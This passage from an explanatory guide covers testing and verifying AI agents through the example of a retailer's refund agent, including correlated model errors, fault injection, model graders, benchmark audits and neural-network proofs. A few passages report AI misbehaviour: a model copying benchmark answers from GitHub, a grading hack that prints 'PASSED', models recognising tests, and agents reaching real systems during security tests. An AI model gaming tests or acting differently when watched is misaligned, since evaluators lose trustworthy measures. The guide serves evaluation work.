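Voting can also be less reliable than the best voter alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a common-cause calculation to votes among three language-model agents. On its harder tasks, it attributes failures of the vote mainly to the two weaker agents failing together, and it cautiously assumes that this is enough to outvote the strongest. Suppose the best agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the other two are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the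 majority is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time, so the retailer would do slightly better to trust the best agent alone. If half of the weaker agents' errors share a cause, the majority is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers borrowed redundancy from hardware, where it works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the benefit doesn't automatically carry over to software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, which is meant to avoid this, several teams separately write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer.

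Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

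Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

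Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the students' programming casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they had found only one pair of identical faults among 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

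Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the published UCLA results. Their own programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The strongest evidence against the critics came from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which the hypothesis of independent failures was also rejected. That experiment used a development process much like UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

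Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but their results also show that voting helps. When they combined their programs in threes, the average failure rate fell from 700 to 40 per million tests, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one per million. An engineer who relied on that prediction would have been far too confident in the system. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

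### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Across a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

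Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore protects well against a single bad program, but less well against mistakes that most programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24 per cent. Programs failed together more often on unusual inputs, where a second check would be most useful. Changing the prompt made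 almost no difference, so the retailer can't create an independent checker by telling the same model to be sceptical.

More accurate models don't solve the problem either, because they share more errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company also shared more errors. When the researchers used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

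Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. (Guneet Kohli works at Apple and is not the Pushmeet Kohli whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed.) The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

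effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the judges always fail together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagree on these questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and several of the models are now old. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on another task. Pairing leading models with weaker, openly available ones reduced the overlap in errors, though it did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

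*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the most extreme result, from 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. If two refund checkers that each miss 2 per cent of errors overlapped that much, they would jointly miss about 1.9 per cent, so the second would catch almost none of the errors the first missed. Using a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no further improvement. The 90 per cent figure comes from one fairly small model, and some of the overlap may arise because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes, so the figure should not be applied to every pair of agents.

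Two different models will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong document. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), which compares checks an agent can make before an irreversible step, therefore varies the source of information separately from the model. If the retailer's old 60-day policy is still in the document store, two checkers that both retrieve it will agree on the wrong refund, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. The payment system's date limit is a more independent check because it uses neither the document nor a language model.

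### People as checkers

The retailer might require an employee to confirm every refund above $100. She can catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as a refund for a kettle whose photograph plainly shows a different brand. If there are 200 such refunds a day and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours of work a day, and customers have to wait. The employee is also a redundant check who will miss some errors herself, and her review's value depends on how often she misses the ones that got past the earlier checks.

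Suppose an AI checker misses 2 per cent of wrong refunds and an employee, working alone, misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.4 per cent of wrong refunds get past both. But if she sees a note that the checker has approved the refund, she may look less carefully. If this raises her miss rate to 70 per cent for the errors that the checker passed, 1.4 per cent get past both. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias, and it includes both accepting wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag. Pan and colleagues list it among the human and organisational causes of AI failures, alongside unclear rules about when to refer a case upwards.

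Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics did not reliably filter out the tool's bad advice, although some might have made the same mistakes without it. The retailer still should not assume that an employee will catch most of the agent's mistakes just because she is allowed to reject them.

An employee who reads only the agent's summary can't notice that the agent misread the date. She should see the customer's message, the photograph and the order record, and ideally make her own decision before she sees the agent's. This takes longer, so the retailer should reserve it for refunds where a mistake would be expensive. Asking for fewer confirmations also helps, because it reduces alert fatigue. If one in 1,000 confirmation requests is wrong, an employee who handles 200 a day will see a mistake only about once a week.

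The retailer can estimate her miss rate by mixing known mistakes into her queue, with safeguards that stop any money from leaving if she approves one. If she misses 9 of 30, the estimate is 30 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 50 per cent. The planted mistakes should include some that the AI checker missed, because those are the ones she is there to catch.

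## Testing behaviour before release

The refund agent now has limits, checks and fallbacks, but the retailer doesn't yet know how it behaves. One test is to give it 1,000 past requests and count how often its decisions match those of the staff. This will show roughly how the agent handles ordinary requests, but models with equally good scores can differ greatly in what they have learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same models several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The versions scored almost equally on the usual test images. Their scores differed much more on pixelated pictures, and on photographs of the eye from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

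Teams therefore run several kinds of test. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, so that experts don't spend their time finding simple errors, such as a date in the wrong format.

### Data and interface checks

*The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, is an early checklist for deciding whether a machine learning system is ready for use. It has 28 tests in four groups, covering data, the model, the surrounding software and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The overall score is the lowest of the four group totals, so thorough testing of the model can't make up for untested data.

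For the refund agent, these checks would confirm that the document store holds exactly one current returns policy and that each tool returns what the agent expects. Suppose an update to the order system switches its dates from month first to day first. An order placed on 3 December now appears as 3/12, which the agent reads as 12 March. When the customer asks for a refund a week after ordering, the agent refuses because it calculates that the order is nearly nine months old. A check that looks up ten known orders would catch this in seconds. Pan and colleagues list such format changes among the common tool failures, along with timeouts and tools that return different answers to the same query. But these checks can't catch a wrong value in the right format, such as a price entered as $4 instead of $40.

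### Tests of required behaviour

Every requirement from stakeholders and every hazard from the analysis should have at least one test. For example, a tester can suspend refunds in the middle of a conversation and check that the agent stops issuing them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this approach popular for language systems with CheckList. A tester lists the abilities a system needs, such as understanding "not", and writes small sets of simple examples for each. Templates make this quick. A tester can combine 20 products, 10 kinds of damage and 5 wordings to generate 1,000 complaints in a few minutes. In one experiment, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

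However, a thousand complaints from one template are much less informative than a thousand from real customers, because an agent that handles one templated complaint will probably handle the rest. Required-behaviour tests also cover only situations that somebody thought to write down.

### The test oracle problem

A tester needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a calculator, the oracle can be a second calculator. For the refund agent, a tester can easily say that the customer should receive $40, but there are thousands of acceptable ways to tell her so and thousands of bad ones. The oracle problem is the difficulty of judging outputs when no single answer is right.

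One solution is to judge what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kept a record of actions in the system being changed, separate from the agent software's own log. If the agent is interrupted, that log may not show whether its last action took effect. The retailer should likewise count refunds in the payment system's records, whatever the agent told the customer.

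Another solution is to write conditions that all good answers meet and all bad ones break. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard for programming tests, where a task is valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. For a refund message, a reasonable attempt is "The reply states the amount and the payment date, and doesn't mention anyone else's order." A rude reply could still pass, and no list of conditions is likely to exclude every bad answer.

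### Metamorphic tests

Testers can avoid part of the oracle problem by comparing two outputs. In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the answer the same or shift it predictably. CheckList includes both kinds of test. The examples below are invented.

| Change to the request | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Misspell one word in ten | Same decision |
| Replace the customer's name | Same decision |
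| Add an angry paragraph | Same decision, though perhaps a more apologetic reply |
| Move the order date from 20 to 40 days ago | Approval becomes refusal |
| Raise the price from $40 to $140 | Still eligible, but an employee has to confirm |
| Remove the photograph of the damage | The agent asks for one, and is never more generous than before |

The tester doesn't need to know the correct decision for the tests in the first three rows, so she can run them on thousands of real messages that nobody has graded. She needs to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same message (researchers at Princeton have measured how much agents vary). If the agent changes its decision on 3 of 100 requests when she repeats them unchanged, 4 changes after she adds misspellings are not evidence of a problem with spelling.

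A metamorphic test can't detect consistent mistakes. An agent that refuses every refund would pass the first three rows perfectly.

### Tests by user group

An average can hide very poor service to a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of customers write in English as a second language, and the agent gets 10 per cent of their requests wrong but only 1 per cent of everyone else's. The overall error rate is only 1.45 per cent, yet these customers experience about a third of the errors. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 50 of theirs, with perhaps five errors, so testers should collect extra requests from small groups.

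The retailer might not know which customers belong to a group, and asking them could be intrusive. It can pay people to write requests in their own words, or check results separately by details it does know, such as whether the customer used a phone. Grouped tests still miss groups nobody listed and combinations of groups, such as people who write in a second language and are returning a gift.

### Fault injection

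The payment system may fail at an awkward moment only a few times a year, so testers cause the failure themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong (2026)* notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Engineers of online services call a version of this method chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench (2026)* traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, which deliberately caused failures in the company's live service. The method is fairly new in agent testing. Only one of the six earlier benchmarks that *ReliabilityBench* compares itself with injected faults, and it did so only partly.

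For the refund agent, an important test is to let a $40 payment go through and then drop the payment system's reply. A carelessly designed agent will pay again. Xu ran this kind of test on a small database. Software without special safeguards performed the action twice in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. A fuller design never repeated the action. It gave each action an identifier so that the database could ignore repeats, kept a lasting log, and checked the database after a crash.

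When Xu switched off only the check that runs after a crash, the software still did not repeat any actions. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. A payment system that accepts each refund only once therefore prevents double payment, but staff may still be unable to tell the customer whether she has her money. The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest version. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The tests replayed stored model responses, so the results apply to the software around a model and not to how a model reacts to trouble.

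Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whole agent systems with AgentChaos, a tool that intercepts the replies an agent receives from its language model and damages some of them. It uses six basic faults: an error message, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30 per cent of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the model's text or its instructions to tools, and can occur once, on every call, on a random 30 per cent of calls, or on the first three calls. These options give 48 configurations, and another 17 combine faults or place them at particular points, for a total of 65.

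The table shows how many percentage points the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell on average across the faults. The figures come from the project's page.

| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a chain of planner, coder and debugger) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (a proposer and a critic debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
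| AutoGen (a coder and an executor take turns) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (several agents revise the work in rounds) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

According to the project's page, the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but the table contradicts this. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other three. The figures do support a narrower conclusion, that the fixed chain is by far the most fragile design whichever model it uses, which is consistent with the risk of failure compounding over the steps of a chain.

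Cut-off replies did the most harm of the six basic faults, and existing diagnostic methods identified them only 4.3 per cent of the time. According to the project's AgentChaos software page, systems typically retried after a server error but passed on a cut-off reply as if it were complete. A fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points. It is a single agent with tools, which makes it the closest of the five to the refund agent. However, the researchers tested it only on a different set of tasks, so its design may not explain the small loss.

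*AgentCheck (2026)* found a similar pattern when it ran five agents through ten tests for each of 12 tool faults. When a tool failed outright, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests on average, depending on the fault. When the tool returned poor data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. The retailer will therefore probably learn more from testing with an out-of-date delivery status than with another timeout.

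Testers can inject only the faults they think of, which may not resemble real faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its faults on public reports about 1,774 projects that connect tools to agents. Of 14,829 failures in the reports, 70 per cent were explicit errors. The researchers gave 25 tasks to agents built from two models and three kinds of surrounding software. They also ran each task with the injector connected but inactive, to check that it did no harm.

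The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Part of this drop was probably unavoidable, because about 91 per cent of the injected faults were permanent and no agent can finish a task that depends on a tool that never works. Iannillo and colleagues accept that public reports contain too many lasting faults and describe the mix as a stress test. The larger model handled the faults no better than the smaller one, but both were fairly small, so the strongest models might differ.

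*Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends running fault-injection experiments at least once a month, with written criteria for an acceptable result. For the lost reply, the retailer might require that the agent never pays twice and that somebody knows within an hour whether the first payment arrived.

### Adversarial search

Random tests rarely find rare defects. If one message in 50,000 triggers a wrong payment, 1,000 random messages will miss it 98 per cent of the time. Wiblin and Harris report that Pushmeet Kohli's team wanted to find such cases with an "adversary", a program that searches for the worst failures it can cause. The adversary is efficient because it chooses each question based on the last answer.

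Suppose a tester asks for a refund on an order from 45 days ago. The agent refuses, but adds that it makes allowances for late deliveries. The tester claims the parcel was late, and the agent asks for the delivery date. She invents one, and by her third message she has found a defect: the agent pays without checking the date against the courier's record. A second language model can run thousands of such conversations overnight, varying the approaches that get furthest.

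People are still useful as testers because they try things a program might not. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, stored files and a memory that lasted between conversations. Some interactions were friendly and others hostile. The retailer could have its fraud investigators spend two weeks testing its system in a similar way.

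Adversarial search does not estimate how often the agent will fail, because the adversary deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures, which most customers don't do. Finding no failures doesn't rule them out either, since the search might have been weak and only a proof can cover every possible input.

### Expert review

Some mistakes are visible only to people who know the work. A refund employee who reads 100 complete conversations may notice that the agent asks grieving relatives three times for a receipt, which breaks no written rule. Some of the conversations should be chosen at random, because if she reads only those that other tests flagged, she will miss mistakes in the rest.

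Reviewers need the underlying records and should form their own opinion before seeing anyone else's. In the review for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged each programming task before reading an automated analysis of it. Reviewing 100 conversations at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, so experts can't review every version of an agent that changes weekly.

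### Model graders

To save time, many teams have a language model grade the outputs. The grader reads the conversation and a set of written criteria, then gives a score. Its scores can vary when it grades the same conversation again, so Iannillo and colleagues had theirs grade each completed run five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and used the median score.

The grading criteria matter as much as the grader. In 27 of their 450 runs with faults, the agent's answer scored reasonably well for fulfilling the task but very low for tool use. In 17 of those runs, the agent had not used a tool at all. A grader that judged only whether the reply looked helpful would pass a refund agent that writes "I've checked your order" without having checked it.

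A model grader needs to be checked against human graders. Suppose two employees grade 200 conversations, settle their differences and find 20 failures. The model catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly fails 9 of the 180 good conversations. It agrees with the employees 93 per cent of the time, but a grader that passed everything would agree 90 per cent of the time. The share of failures the model catches (75 per cent) and the share of good conversations it wrongly fails (5 per cent) are more useful figures to report.

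Now suppose the model grades 10,000 new conversations, 100 of which are failures. It will mark about 75 of those and 495 good ones, so it reports a failure rate of 5.7 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. Testers can correct for this:

true rate = (share marked − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate) = (5.7 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) = 1%

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which was estimated here from only nine mistakes. If the real rate were 5.7 per cent instead of 5, the formula would give no failures. When failures are rare, using the model to choose conversations for people to read is safer than letting it produce the final figure.

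People also disagree, and a model can't be expected to match them more closely than they match each other. Iannillo and colleagues used a model to classify their failure reports and had two researchers independently label 117 of them. They report a kappa of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for how long it lasted. The agreement is high, perhaps because the categories were concrete. OpenAI compared human reviewers with AI agents supervised by a researcher, and the two groups agreed on the type of fault in only 74 per cent of cases. The human reviewers were more than twice as likely as the agents to say that a test let incomplete work pass.

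### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The retailer should keep its useful tests and rerun them whenever it changes the agent. AWS recommends blocking a release that fails these tests and adding new ones every quarter from failures in real use. For example, if the agent once refunded a kettle twice, the retailer should permanently keep that conversation as a test.

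Engineers can require ordinary software to pass every regression test, but this rule doesn't work for an agent whose answers vary. An agent that passes each of 300 tests 99 per cent of the time will pass all of them in only about 5 per cent of attempts, so the rule would usually block a release in which nothing had changed. The retailer could instead run each test several times and compare the pass rate with the previous version's, but treat a single leaked address as a reason to stop the release.

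Regression tests mainly catch old mistakes that return. They also become less useful as developers adjust the prompt until every test passes, because the agent may do better on the tests without doing better with customers.

### Faulty tests

Tests contain mistakes too, as OpenAI found in two audits in 2026. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. An agent receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, OpenAI helped select 500 of the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and three experts reviewed each one.

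OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of these tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. For example, one test would work only if the agent had created a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

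*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* calculates that about 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4 per cent) were faulty. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of them. An audit of failures is also good at finding tests that are too strict but tends to miss lenient ones, because a model that passes a lenient test appears to have solved the task.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it a few months later. An automatic filter marked 286 of its 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of all tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

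Dan and colleagues repaired or removed even more, 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. For 223 of them, they changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop unrelated tests from running, so 480 is not a count of worthless tasks. After one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second, who had not seen the original task or its solution, had to solve the task from the new text alone. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

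The retailer can use versions of these methods that take less work. Before testing the agent, the retailer should run the tests on replies that experienced staff consider correct, which should all pass, and on a dummy agent that refuses everyone, which should fail. Dan and colleagues similarly confirmed that the known solution to each task passed and an empty one failed.

Anyone who claims that a test is unfair should have to show it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents? (2026)*, an audit of another set of programming tasks, accepted no claim of error on judgement alone. To prove that a test was too strict, the auditing agent had to write a solution that followed the instructions and show that the test rejected it. In the same way, an employee could write a refund reply that follows the policy but fails the test. The team should also check some of the tests the agent passes,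 since nobody has a reason to complain about those.

### Contamination and recognising tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included material from the test. Public web pages may contain both the questions and the answers, so a model trained on them may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

To check for contamination, OpenAI had one model try to elicit memorised details of each SWE-bench Verified task from another. The first model had 15 turns per task and changed its approach after each reply. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given little more than a task's identification number, Google's model reproduced the exact fix.

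Evidence that a model remembers some test tasks does not show how much of its score comes from memory. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards (2026)* separates whether solutions were available during training from whether the agent could reach them during the test. It found many benchmarks open to contamination but fewer confirmed cases.

An agent with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers without having memorised them. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied known solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They also showed that a program could get full marks under the original grading system without fixing anything, by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED". They now grade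 each solution in a copy of the environment that the agent has never touched.

The retailer's tests are private, so contamination is more likely to come from its own staff. A developer who pastes a failed test into the prompt as an example gives the agent the answer, so a later pass on that test is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The retailer should keep a set of test conversations that developers never see, and replace any that leak.

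A model may also recognise a test from details such as a customer called "Test User" or a shop with only five products. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with real customers, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Realistic names, orders and prices reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

### Tests that reach real systems

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents affected real systems. Pan and colleagues used these cases to illustrate all four levels of failure. The testers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards, and some of the agents used network connections that the testers had left open. A badly configured test environment can therefore do harm before release, so the test environment needs its own hazard analysis.

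The refund agent could cause smaller accidents of this kind. Suppose a tester copies 5,000 real orders into the test environment to make it realistic, and forgets to change the email addresses. The agent then sends thousands of customers decisions about refunds they never requested. If the test payment tool still has the password for the live one, the agent also pays them.

The analysis should cover the commands that people give as well as those the agent gives. For example, nobody might be on duty at night to stop a test. The environment should hold no live passwords or real addresses and should block every network connection the test does not need. Dan and colleagues let their agents contact only the service that runs the model. Before each round of tests, somebody at the retailer should try, from inside the environment, to open an outside website and to pay one cent, and start the tests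 only if both attempts fail.

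## Proving that a property always holds

A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas adversarial search can miss failures. For example, an engineer might prove that total refunds on an order never exceed the price paid, whatever the customer writes.

Checking the inputs one at a time would take far too long, even for a small neural network. An image of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images. Proofs about neural networks therefore have to cover whole sets of inputs at once.

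### Asking infinitely many questions

A tester normally gives a network one input and follows it through to an answer. Pushmeet Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that his team instead put in a whole space of inputs and worked out which answers could come from it, which amounts to asking infinitely many questions at once. This is possible because a few boundaries can enclose infinitely many points. Kohli's example was the room they were sitting in, whose four walls, floor and ceiling enclose every point inside it.

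The method comes from software analysis, where engineers call it abstract interpretation. It replaces exact values with simple shapes, and each operation with a rule that turns one shape into the next. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the new shape may be larger than necessary, but it must contain every value the real operation could produce. A method that meets this condition is sound, meaning that whatever it proves about the shape is also true of the network. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes an analyser called AI² that applied the approach to image-recognition networks in 2018. Kohli thought networks were in one respect easier to analyse than ordinary programs, because they repeat a few simple operations.

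### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number a lowest and a highest value. Interval bound propagation computes a box for each layer of a network from the box for the layer before it. Suppose a small network has two inputs, x and y, and two units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x − y), and its output is the first unit minus the second. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and y can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

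1. The lowest value of x + y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the highest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The lowest value of x − y is also 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the highest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
3. These values are all positive, so ReLU changes nothing and each unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

This proves that the output is always below 0.5. It can't prove that the output is below 0.3, although that is also true. The output is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The method overestimates the range because it treats the two units as unrelated. For the output to reach 0.4, x would have to be 1.1 in the first unit and 0.9 in the second.

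When a sound method fails to prove a property, the property may be false or the bounds may be loose. An engineer can tighten the bounds by splitting the box of inputs into smaller boxes. If she divides the range of x into four equal parts and repeats the calculation for each, the upper bound on the output falls to 0.25, which proves "below 0.3". But each input divided this way multiplies the number of boxes by four, so five inputs give 1,024 boxes, and a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

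She can also use a shape called a zonotope, which represents how the units are related. She writes x as 1 + 0.1a and y as 0.1b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The units become 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b and 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b. When she subtracts the second from the first, the a terms cancel and leave 0.2b, which gives the exact range. Zonotopes lose this exactness when a unit's input could be either positive or negative, because ReLU changes negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

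No known method is both exact and fast for every network. The problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so in practice computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Tools for large networks are therefore usually inexact and sometimes fail to prove a property that holds.

### Training against the bounds

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a paper that Kohli co-wrote, did this with interval bounds. For each training example, the program draws a small box around the input, computes the worst output the bounds allow, and adjusts the parameters to improve it. The quantity it tries to reduce is:

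training loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

The weight κ starts at 1, so the network first learns the task in the usual way. The program then gradually lowers κ and enlarges the box. Computing the bounds takes only about as much work as running the network twice, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), but finding a good schedule for each new data set can take many experiments.

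The tiny network shows roughly why this training helps and how it can worsen performance. Suppose training changed the units to ReLU(1 + y) and ReLU(1 − y). Inside the box, the output would still be 2y, but interval bounds would now give its exact range. However, the new network ignores x, so it would do worse on any task where x matters outside the box.

Networks trained this way are much less accurate on real images than ordinary networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value moved by up to 2 steps out of 255. When the training and the proof allowed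 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An ordinary network had reached 99.37 per cent on these pictures by 2019, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). That network was probably much larger, so the training method doesn't account for the whole gap.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that earlier researchers had often tuned their methods poorly and reported only one compromise between accuracy and provability. With careful tuning, many methods did better than their inventors had reported, but newer methods had less of an advantage over older ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improved the compromise by having the network also learn from a second network trained to resist attacks.

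### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, and return the label that the network gives most often. A small change to the original image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change many of the votes. With two classes, the winning label can't change unless somebody alters the image by at least:

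radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90 per cent, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p is 99 per cent, the radius is 1.16. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

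Cohen and his colleagues applied the method to full-size photographs from ImageNet, which no other certified defence could handle at the time. Their best system for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of the photographs correctly and had a guarantee for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

The tester can only estimate p by sampling, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Taking more samples reduces that chance. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which must run the network many times for each answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times faster, but it replaces the network near each image with a simpler approximation, which weakens the guarantee if the approximation is poor.

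### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs. The table lists some of the problems.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
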